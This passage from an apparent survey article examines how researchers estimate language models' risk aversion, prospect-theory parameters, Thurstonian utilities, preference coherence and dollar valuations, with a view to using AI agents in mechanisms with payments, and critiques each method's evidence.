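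Buchanan and Foster assume a quadratic utility function, x − βx², where x is a portfolio's return. Averaging it over the possible returns gives V = μ − β(μ² + SD²), where μ is the expected return and SD the standard deviation, both in percentage points. If β is zero, V depends only on expected return, and a positive β means risk aversion. The scores for A and B should then differ by κ times the difference in V, where κ measures how strongly the model responds to a difference in utility.

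For seven open models, the researchers read the scores and ran a regression on 680 pairs of portfolios. The coefficient on μ is κ and the coefficient on μ² + SD² is −κβ, so β is the second coefficient divided by the first, with the sign reversed. Scores weren't available for five closed models, so the researchers asked each of these models about 400 pairs, 20 times each, and found the κ and β that made the observed answers most likely. They presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option.

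The third column of the table below converts β into a coefficient of relative risk aversion, assuming that the portfolio is everything the agent owns. The coefficient is calculated at a return of zero, where it equals 200β. The last three columns are scores on tests of rationality, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | β | Relative risk aversion | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant alternatives |
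|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.6 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.7 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.9 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
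| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.4 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 1.6 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 1.8 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 2.3 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |

All twelve models are risk averse, and the differences between them are large enough to affect users. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 40%. An agent with a β below 0.0043 prefers the riskier portfolio, so both Qwen models would usually pick it and GPT-4o would usually pick the safer one. The implied coefficients of 0.6–2.3 are similar to those Mikaelson and colleagues reported for four frontier models at stakes of $10 million.

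These estimates are weaker evidence about the utility of money than they seem. The formula implies that Ministral's utility peaks at a return of 44%, so Ministral would rather earn 44% than 60%. Returns of 60% are not unusual for a portfolio with a standard deviation of 55%, and nothing suggests that Ministral would turn the extra money down. Also, μ² is at most 324 in this experiment while SD² reaches 3,025, so β is mostly a penalty on variance. An agent that valued every dollar equally but disliked variance would produce almost the same estimates.

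The formula also fits randomly drawn pairs of portfolios less well than the pairs used for the main estimates, which the researchers chose to make estimation precise. It explained 89–98% of the variation in the open models' scores on the chosen pairs but 48–71% on the random ones, although β itself changed by no more than 12%. To check their method, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β they had chosen, and the method recovered it.

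### Consistent rankings, unstable strengths

The models ranked portfolios consistently. In the monotonicity test, every model was more likely to choose the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. In the continuity test, one portfolio gradually changed from worse than a fixed alternative to better, and all twelve models switched their preference somewhere along the way. Transitivity requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Claude Haiku 4.5 satisfied it 86% of the time, and the others at least 95% of the time.

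The models scored much lower when the two options were identical. An agent without a position bias would choose each label half the time and score 1, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 because they nearly always gave the same label. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it also affects close decisions. In the seven open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios that the fitted formula rated equally.

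Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others affected every model's choice between the original two, though it should not have. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%. Llama looks far more stable, but its choices also respond very weakly to anything. Its κ is 0.039, so it chooses a portfolio worth 10 percentage points more to it only about 60% of the time. Gemma's κ is 1.48, so it chooses a portfolio worth one percentage point more to it 81% of the time.

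Dividing the change in log odds by κ gives the extra return that would have had the same effect. If each average score is treated as a single comparison, this is about 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4, 4.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and 6.5 for Gemma 2. By this measure, Gemma 4 is the steadiest of the seven open models.

Buchanan and Foster reasonably conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. Stable rankings might be enough for a voting procedure that uses only rankings, but a mechanism with payments also needs the strengths. An irrelevant option that changes an agent's valuation by several percentage points can change both the price and the winner.

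Even the degree of risk aversion depends on how the options are presented. Showing the same portfolios as a compact table lowered β from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 (8B), which made it nearly risk neutral, and from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral.

### Does a one-token answer represent a model that reasons?

A model forced to answer in one token has no room to reason first. Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to fast, intuitive judgment in people and describe the result as the preference a model has before it reasons. Many current agents reason at length before they act, but none of the twelve models in the study is of that kind.

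The researchers also let four small open models explain their reasoning before choosing. All four remained risk averse. β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 (8B). The models' choices also became more decisive, but their position bias did not shrink. Llama's bias toward the first option grew to the equivalent of about 14 percentage points of return.

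For these four models, the one-token answer gave the right sign but not a reliable size. The study did not test frontier reasoning models, so applying its estimates to them would be a mistake.

### Utility of wealth from contracts

A utility curve can also be estimated one dollar at a time, without assuming a formula. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it didn't. Before each decision, the model stated its probability of success, and it could see its past results and running profit. The researchers ran 512 such series, choosing the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

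They grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, w, and found the stated probability p that best separated accepted contracts from refused ones at each w. A model that maximizes expected utility is indifferent at this threshold, so p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w). Rearranging gives:

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p)/p

The threshold therefore measures how much the next dollar is worth compared with the last one. They are worth the same if the threshold is 50%, and the next dollar is worth two-thirds as much if the threshold is 60%. Repeating the calculation at each level of profit, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, gives the whole curve.

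The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. Every model's utility curve rose with wealth and flattened as it rose, so every model appeared risk averse. The researchers measured how risk averse each model was using absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, which is the relative coefficient without the factor of wealth. For most models, it was roughly constant at wealth levels of −$2 and above, and smaller but still positive below that. Barkan and colleagues think this decrease weakly resembles the behavior of people, who often take more risks when they are losing.

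Taken literally, such curves have absurd consequences. Suppose a model's threshold were 60% at every level of wealth. Each additional dollar would be worth two-thirds as much as the one before, so all possible winnings together would be worth only three times the first dollar won. Losing $2 would lower utility by 3.75 times the value of that first dollar, so the model would have to refuse a coin toss that might lose it $2, however much it could win.

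More likely, something other than the utility of money raises the thresholds. The prompt includes an instruction to maximize profit, which implies a threshold of exactly 50%. But it also includes instructions to decline contracts the model isn't confident about and to be more careful after failures, so a model that follows these instructions will look risk averse.

The calculation also uses the stated probabilities as given, although every model was overconfident. A model that states a 70% chance of success but bets as if the chance were 50% would appear risk averse even if it valued every dollar equally. Barkan and colleagues point out that stated confidence predicts decisions well, but this would also be true if the model always exaggerated its confidence in the same way.

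Exaggeration could also explain the drop below −$2. A model must fail at least three times to reach −$3, and several models reduced their stated confidence as failures accumulated. If they exaggerate less after failing, the measured threshold falls without any change in utility. The lowest part of the curve is also based on very few decisions, since even a model that accepted everything would reach −$8 in only two of the 512 series. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, so the results have the same limitation as one-token answers.

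### When risk attitude depends on wealth

If the curves are right, these models would show an income effect only below −$2. Constant absolute risk aversion means exponential utility, so from −$2 upward they would value a given gamble the same at any level of wealth. Below −$2, they would pay more for the same risky contract than when they were ahead.

This income effect might apply only to gambles. An agent with utility ln(value + money), where "value" is the dollar value of the items it owns, is less cautious about a given gamble when it is richer, but it would pay up to $10 for an item worth $10 whether it had $100 or $1,000. A risk attitude that depends on wealth therefore causes problems for mechanisms that sell uncertain things or use random outcomes, but it may cause none when every outcome is certain. Only a test with certain outcomes at different levels of wealth can show whether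 it causes problems there too.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models under limited resources by having them play no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips into the pot and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. Each condition had 30 sessions of 100 hands. When every player at the table was a copy of the same model, GPT-5.4 chose to put chips into the pot in about 45% of hands, compared with 18–23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

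The researchers then raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still started with 1,000 chips. Participation fell by nearly five percentage points per increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and by about two for GPT-5.4, which mainly responded by raising less often. Gemini barely changed. In a separate test, the researchers reduced only one player's chips. Most models became more cautious with fewer chips, GPT-5.4 raised less often, and Gemini again changed little.

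Poker can't isolate a preference, because a player who only wants to maximize its average winnings should also adjust its strategy when its chips run low compared with the blinds. Rong and colleagues do not estimate a utility function. Most of the poker players became more cautious as they got poorer, as an agent with logarithmic utility would, while most of the contractors appeared to become less cautious. In the St. Petersburg game, where Huang and colleagues stated the model's wealth outright, ten of 28 models hardly responded to a hundredfold increase in it. These results don't show a consistent effect of wealth on models' choices.

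### Prospect theory in 20 models and 360 people

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, drops total wealth altogether. People in this theory value gains and losses from a reference point, and they also misjudge probabilities. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, fitted a version of it to the choices of 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Their version has four parameters:

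- **Curvature, σ.** The value of a gain x is x^σ, and the value of a loss of x is −x^σ. A σ of 1 is a straight line. Below 1, the agent tends to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. For gains, the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 − σ.
- **Probability weighting, γ.** A probability p counts as p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). If γ is 1, there is no distortion. If it is below 1, small probabilities count for too much.
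- **Decisiveness over gains and decisiveness over losses.** These two numbers show how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At zero, it chooses at random.

The usual version has one decisiveness parameter and a loss-aversion multiplier, which makes losses count for more than gains. But if every outcome of a choice is a loss, only the product of these two parameters affects behavior, so they can't be estimated separately from such choices.

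All the questions came from three pairs of options: a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96; an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500; and a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. Each pair also appeared as losses. Sometimes the prompt stated the probabilities, and sometimes it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation.

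The models fell into two groups. Among the frontier models, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to reason, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected value (EV). The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. They were also much more sensitive to the order of the options, whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, and whether they were asked for an explanation. Neither group closely resembled people, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with EV maximization, though the researchers had picked gambles that tend to bring out departures from it.

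With stated probabilities, the fitted curvature hardly differs between the groups. σ is 0.81–0.87 for the three reasoning models, 0.79–0.93 for the four conversational ones and 0.87 for people. The reasoning and conversational models differ in decisiveness, which is 711 or more for the former and below 250 for the latter. On this evidence, the main problem with conversational models is that they choose inconsistently, which a more accurate utility curve wouldn't fix.

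The σ values are unreliable because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine a curve. The best fit for GPT-5.1 has σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, but Ge and colleagues also report a 95% confidence interval for σ of 1.28–1.35, which doesn't contain 0.87. An alternative fit has σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16. Both fits predict the EV-maximizing choice on all three questions, as does a straight line with undistorted probabilities. But the two fits imply very different certainty equivalents for the 80% chance of 5,000. The first implies about 3,520, a risk premium of 12%, and the second about 4,320, a risk premium of −8%.

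The lists of past payoffs provide better evidence, since each random list is a slightly different gamble. The estimated σ is 1.01 for GPT-5.1, 0.99 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.98 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with confidence intervals that span 0.96 to 1.03. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because the decisiveness values are identical in every refit of the formula to simulated data. Even so, the estimates are good evidence that these models have nearly linear utility over payoffs of up to 5,000. For the conversational models, σ ranges from 0.83 to 1.57, and the formula predicts their choices poorly.

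### Training in mathematical reasoning

To find out what produces the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a developer and size but differ in training. With stated probabilities, decisiveness over gains was 57 for the conversational Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000, the maximum allowed, for the version trained in mathematics. It was 56 for the conversational Qwen3-30B and 726 for the reasoning version, and 215 and 1,000 for the corresponding versions of Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the version trained to reason was also much closer to maximizing EV.

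Olmo's developers released copies of the model from several stages of training, which helps narrow down the cause of the gap. The gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Two later stages, one based on preferences between answers and one that rewards correct answers, did not systematically change it. Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the gap.

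These comparisons don't show whether the training changes a model's preferences or only leads it to calculate before it answers. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not make them EV maximizers, but the prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify it afterward. The advantage is also less consistent when models must judge from past payoffs. On those questions, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B had a decisiveness of only 7 over gains and 0.8 over losses.

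Reasoning doesn't always lead to risk neutrality, either. The four small models in Buchanan and Foster's study stayed risk averse when they reasoned about portfolios, even though the prompt gave them the expected returns and maximizing expected value only required picking the larger number. One possible explanation for both results is that a reasoning model applies the textbook method for the kind of problem it recognizes, calculating expected value for a simple bet and balancing risk and return for an investment. Such a model would have no single utility function for money, even if researchers could estimate one precisely from either task.

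## Utility rankings over many outcomes and quantities of goods

Gambles over money test only a small part of what an agent might value. When an agent decides whether to accept payment for something, it must weigh money against tasks, possessions or other people's welfare. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single scale that covers all of these. The study, led by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was the first to fit utilities to language models' choices among hundreds of unrelated outcomes.

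### From forced choices to utilities

The researchers used 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. In some, the model receives something, such as a kayak, $10 or an apartment in New York. Others concern the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. Each prompt contains two outcomes, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to answer only "A" or "B". The prompt doesn't mention a user or a goal, so the choices show the model's default preferences.

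The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so an algorithm selected pairs in rounds. After each round, it estimated the utilities and chose new pairs from outcomes with similar estimates and few comparisons so far. Mazeika and colleagues reported a total of 8,965 pairs, about 7% of those possible, in a later version of the study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

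The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In this model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The difference between the utilities of x and y is then also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The agent picks x whenever this difference is positive, which has probability

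P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the agent picks x with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. A computer then searches for the means and standard deviations that best predict all the observed choices.

The softmax formula comes from a similar model that assumes equal noise for every option. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own mean utility and its own amount of noise, so it has 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes.

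Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the utilities have no natural zero or unit. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) refits such utilities in different deployment contexts. It sets a zero by including "no change" as an outcome, alongside sums from $1 to $100 million that the model either gets or owes.

### Coherence in 23 models

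Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 18 open and five proprietary models and tested the utilities on randomly chosen pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. For 92.0% of these pairs, GPT-4o's utilities correctly predicted which outcome the model chose more often. The same procedure applied to random answers scored 50.3%.

The fit improved with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. This score had a correlation of 0.76 with predictive accuracy. More capable models were also more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues put the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models, but the figure they later gave for GPT-4o, a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, corresponds to about 2.5%. Random answers produced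 cycles about 33% of the time.

Larger models also seem to represent these utilities internally. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict each outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance for Llama 3.2 (1B), but for larger models they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

Utility functions fit the choices of newer models just as well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, using separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and no model scored below 88.9% in any set. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, so size may matter less than it did in 2025. A later section covers whether high-utility outcomes also motivate these models.

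These accuracy figures are better evidence for the order of the utilities than for the distances between them. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the outcome that the model chose more than half the time, so any set of utilities in the same order would score the same. Randomly chosen pairs also include many easy comparisons, such as an asteroid impact against a coffee mug. A mechanism with payments depends on hard comparisons, where a small change in price should change the decision.

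### Utilities of lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities capture more than the order of its preferences by adding lotteries to the outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. A model has the expected-utility property if its utility for a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the possible outcomes. The researchers estimated both quantities from forced choices and recorded the average gap between them.

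The gap was smaller in more capable models. The correlation between its size and the MMLU score was −0.87, or −0.68 when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. In one case without stated probabilities, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

This property is demanding because it depends on the spacing between utilities as well as their order. Suppose a model's fitted utilities are −2 for $0, 0.6 for $50 and 1 for $100. If the property holds, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of −0.5, the average of the utilities for $0 and $100, and so rank well below a sure $50. A model that maximizes expected dollar value would instead be indifferent between the two, so its utility for the lottery would be 0.6, which is 1.1 above the predicted value.

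Even the best models in the study did not satisfy the property closely. The average gaps ranged from roughly 1.0 down to roughly 0.3, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. The study's results on quantities show that even a gap of 0.3 is large compared with the differences that matter for risk attitudes.

### Quantities and exchange rates

The researchers next asked about different quantities of the same good, such as saving 10 or 100 lives in a given country. After estimating a separate utility for each quantity N, they fitted a logarithmic curve to the results for each good:

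U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The slope a measures how strongly the model's choices respond to quantity, and b is the utility of one unit. Each doubling of the quantity adds the same utility, a ln(2).

Two such curves give an exchange rate. Setting the utility of N units of good X equal to that of M units of good Y gives

M = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y) × N^(a_X/a_Y)

Suppose b is 1 for X and 0 for Y. If both slopes are 0.5, the exponent of N is 1, and each unit of X is worth e² (about 7.4) units of Y at any quantity. If the slope is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, one unit of X is worth 2.7 units of Y, but 100 units of X are worth only 27. Equal quantities of the two goods have the same value at 7.4 units, and above that Y is worth more. A single exchange rate therefore describes the model's preferences only if the two slopes are equal.

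The study's most widely discussed results are exchange rates of this kind. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Such rates can come from fairly weak preferences if the model's utility rises slowly with quantity. With a slope of 0.2 for both goods, a tenfold exchange rate requires a utility difference of only 0.46. If each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would favor one group over an equal number from the other 74% of the time.

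Money was among the 500 outcomes, but the published quantity curves don't include it. The reported results cover lives of people from 11 countries, lives of people with six religious outlooks, and years of healthy life for 13 individuals, including GPT-4o itself. The appendix shows the fitted curves only for years of healthy life, from 0.1 to 10 years.

A separate experiment used money, offering models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of up to five years. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, the researchers infer that it values money in a year half as much as money now. This holds only if the model's utility for money is linear over that range, but the same study describes utility for other goods as logarithmic.

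### How well the logarithm fits

Mazeika and colleagues found that the logarithm "often achieves a very good fit", and GPT-4o's utilities for years of healthy life lie close to the fitted curves. But they reported no comparison with other curves, and they dropped any good whose mean squared error was above 0.05.

That cutoff is lenient. Suppose a model's true utility curve is proportional to N^0.3 and rises by four units, the full height of the published chart, between 0.1 and 10 years. If the quantities are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the best logarithmic fit would have a mean squared error of about 0.04, so the good would stay in the analysis. The error would be about 0.10 for a square-root curve and about 0.24 for a straight line, so the cutoff would exclude both. But if utility rose by only 1.8 units over the whole range, even a straight line would pass.

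If the expected-utility property holds, a logarithmic curve corresponds to a relative risk aversion coefficient of 1, and N^0.3 to a coefficient of 0.7. The published fits can't reliably distinguish the two curves.

### Does the curve show diminishing marginal utility?

The spacing of Thurstonian utilities comes from how often a model's choices vary, which may have nothing to do with how much each further unit is worth to the model. The logarithmic curve therefore may not be evidence of diminishing marginal utility, although it shows this if taken literally.

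Consider an agent that values every dollar equally but misjudges amounts in proportion to their size. It perceives an amount N as N × e^ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and it picks whichever amount looks larger. It therefore chooses N₁ over N₂ when ln(N₁) + ε₁ is greater than ln(N₂) + ε₂, which has probability

Φ( [ln(N₁) − ln(N₂)] / (s√2) )

This is the Thurstonian formula, with μ equal to ln(N) and σ equal to s. If s is 0.5, the agent chooses $200 over $100 84% of the time, and $2 million over $1 million just as often. A researcher would find a perfect logarithmic fit even though the agent's utility for money is linear. Psychologists have long known that people perceive quantities in a similar way, distinguishing them more by ratio than by difference.

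Lotteries could show which explanation is right. If the expected-utility property held exactly, the fitted curve would have the curvature that determines risk attitudes, because any other spacing would predict the wrong choices between gambles. An agent that valued every dollar equally would fail the test if researchers used the logarithmic curve fitted to its choices. The gaps shrink in more capable models, which is therefore some evidence that the utilities reflect more than noise.

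The remaining gap is too large for the results to establish much about curvature. A gamble that pays $50 or $150 with equal probability is worth $86.60 to an agent with logarithmic utility and $100 to a risk-neutral one. At the steepest slope that fits the published chart, about 0.87, those two amounts differ by 0.12 in utility. The average gap in the best models is about 0.3, more than twice as large. The published averages also combine lotteries over many kinds of outcomes, so they don't show how well the property holds for money.

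The curve also gives implausible predictions for gambles that can pay nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with this curve would refuse any gamble that could leave it with zero units, however good the odds. Yet the OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested gave up guaranteed tokens for an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Adding some existing wealth to the formula would fix this, but it would also make the curve nearly straight for small amounts, so doubling $1 would no longer matter as much as doubling $1 million.

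If a model is indifferent between N units of a good and M dollars, it stays indifferent however its utilities are rescaled, so this part of the result doesn't depend on noise. If utility is logarithmic in both the good and money, with the same slope, M is proportional to N and every unit of the good has the same dollar value. If the good's slope is half that of money, the good's dollar value grows with the square root of its quantity, so each additional unit is worth fewer dollars than the last.

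Both patterns are compatible with quasilinear preferences, which don't restrict how the value of a good changes with its quantity. Income effects would violate quasilinearity, but the forced choices can't reveal them because each outcome stands alone and the prompt doesn't state the model's wealth. Logarithmic curves are therefore not evidence of income effects. Asking for dollar values directly, as in the study by Ford and colleagues, comes closer to what a mechanism needs.

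### Indifference and the missing neutral option

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express indifference, and this affects the exchange rates inferred from its answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries with and without a neutral option. With that option, the model consistently valued lives equally. When it had to answer on a four-point scale without a neutral option, it ranked the countries.

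The model tends not to rank the lives when it has that option, which suggests that an exchange rate of ten to one overstates how much it would give up for its preference. The forced choices may still be meaningful, since a person might also say that all lives are equal and then show a consistent bias when forced to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference in forced choices by always picking the same letter. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model treats as indifference. This treatment improved predictions of held-out choices for a wide range of models, which is good evidence that position bias appears mainly when preferences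 are weak.

However, answering "A" in both orders can reflect a weak preference rather than indifference. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should prefer the money at $3,100, but it might still answer "A" in both orders because that preference was too weak to overcome the position bias. The example places the value of a car between $1,000 and $10,000, and a seller setting a price would want to know how much of that range produces "A" in both orders.

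The wording of the outcomes adds another uncertainty, because each outcome describes a change from an unstated starting point, which different models may imagine differently. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the later version and report that it causes little distortion in practice. But the starting point matters for money, because the utility of receiving $10,000 depends on how much the recipient already has.

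### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If a model with coherent preferences prefers a decent generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of consistency with "ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome from the *Utility Engineering* set: the original, three worse versions and three better ones.

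The ladders vary quality or severity, not the number of units. Ajayi and colleagues removed outcomes that differed only in quantity, including all 17 sums of money in the original set, from $1 to $100 million. Their results challenge the general claim of coherent utilities but don't directly test the logarithmic quantity curves.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people marked 35 of them for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways:

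- **Pairs.** It compared every two versions on a ladder, in both orders. A ladder passed if at least 95% of the answers matched the intended order, and 123 did.
- **Properties.** It judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones.
- **Rankings.** It put all seven versions in order, and 109 ladders passed with an exact match.

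One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The order of the versions in each ladder is fairly reliable, but the property check is much weaker evidence that each step changed only one thing.

When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare each version with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times, again with both orders. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls as the versions improve.

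On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning. Its last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
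| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent but scale does not. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 (8B), a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results are reasonable evidence against a simple link between size and coherence, though they come largely from one family of models.

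The evidence about reasoning is less clear, because a completely flat curve never falls and so passes the main test. Reasoning increased the share of passing curves for five of the six models, but it reduced the share with a significant upward trend for all six. Part of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate but also the fewest curves with an upward trend. A flat curve provides no evidence that a model can rank small improvements in order, though it isn't necessarily a mistake. A model might reasonably prefer saving a child's life to every outcome on a personal-finance ladder.

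The test is also strict about small errors. If a model's true win rates rose steadily from 20% to 80% and its 20 answers to each question were independent, chance alone would produce at least one dip in roughly three-quarters of its curves. Chance probably had a smaller effect in practice, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and most win rates were close to 0% or 100%.

These results can be reconciled with the high accuracy reported in *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o's choices departed from its fitted ranking 8% of the time. If departures at that rate are independent, 44% of curves with seven points will contain at least one. Not every departure makes a curve fall, but a model can fit a single ranking well over random pairs and still fail many ladder tests. The errors are probably concentrated among outcomes that are close in value.

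The pass rate also differed by subject. With reasoning, it averaged 89% for ladders about life and species, 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that, on contested subjects, models reproduce disagreements in their training data. There are too few ladders to show this convincingly, with four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

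The contrast between direct and indirect comparisons is the most important finding for a mechanism with payments. Almost any model will choose $200 over $100 when it sees both amounts. But a bidder has to compare each amount with the item for sale, and a model that accepts $100 for an item but refuses $200 has no usable price. The 17 sums of money that Ajayi and colleagues left out would be a natural set of amounts for testing how often this happens.

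## Dollar values and a direct test of quasilinearity

A mechanism that uses payments needs a price from each participant, and the simplest way to get one from a language model is to ask. Developers increasingly build agents that give a model a description of someone's preferences, ask what that person would pay for various options, and act on the answers. Ford and colleagues tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. Their hypothesis is the simplest form of quasilinearity, in which each item has one dollar value and an offer is worth that value minus its listed price.

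### Two questions and two checks

The researchers ask about dollar values in two ways. In an item question, they describe something, such as a flight, and ask for the most the user would pay for it. In a comparison question, they describe two offers with listed prices and ask how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second offer could cost more and still be as good as the first, while a negative answer means it would have to cost less.

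Suppose a fast flight is worth $300 to the user and costs $250, while a slow flight is worth $220 and costs $150. The user gains $50 from the fast flight and $70 from the slow one, so the answer to the comparison question should be +$20.

In general, the answer r for item x at price p and item y at price q solves U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, where U is the dollar value of an item. Rearranging gives

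r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

This formula leads to two checks, which Ford and colleagues call P1 and P2.

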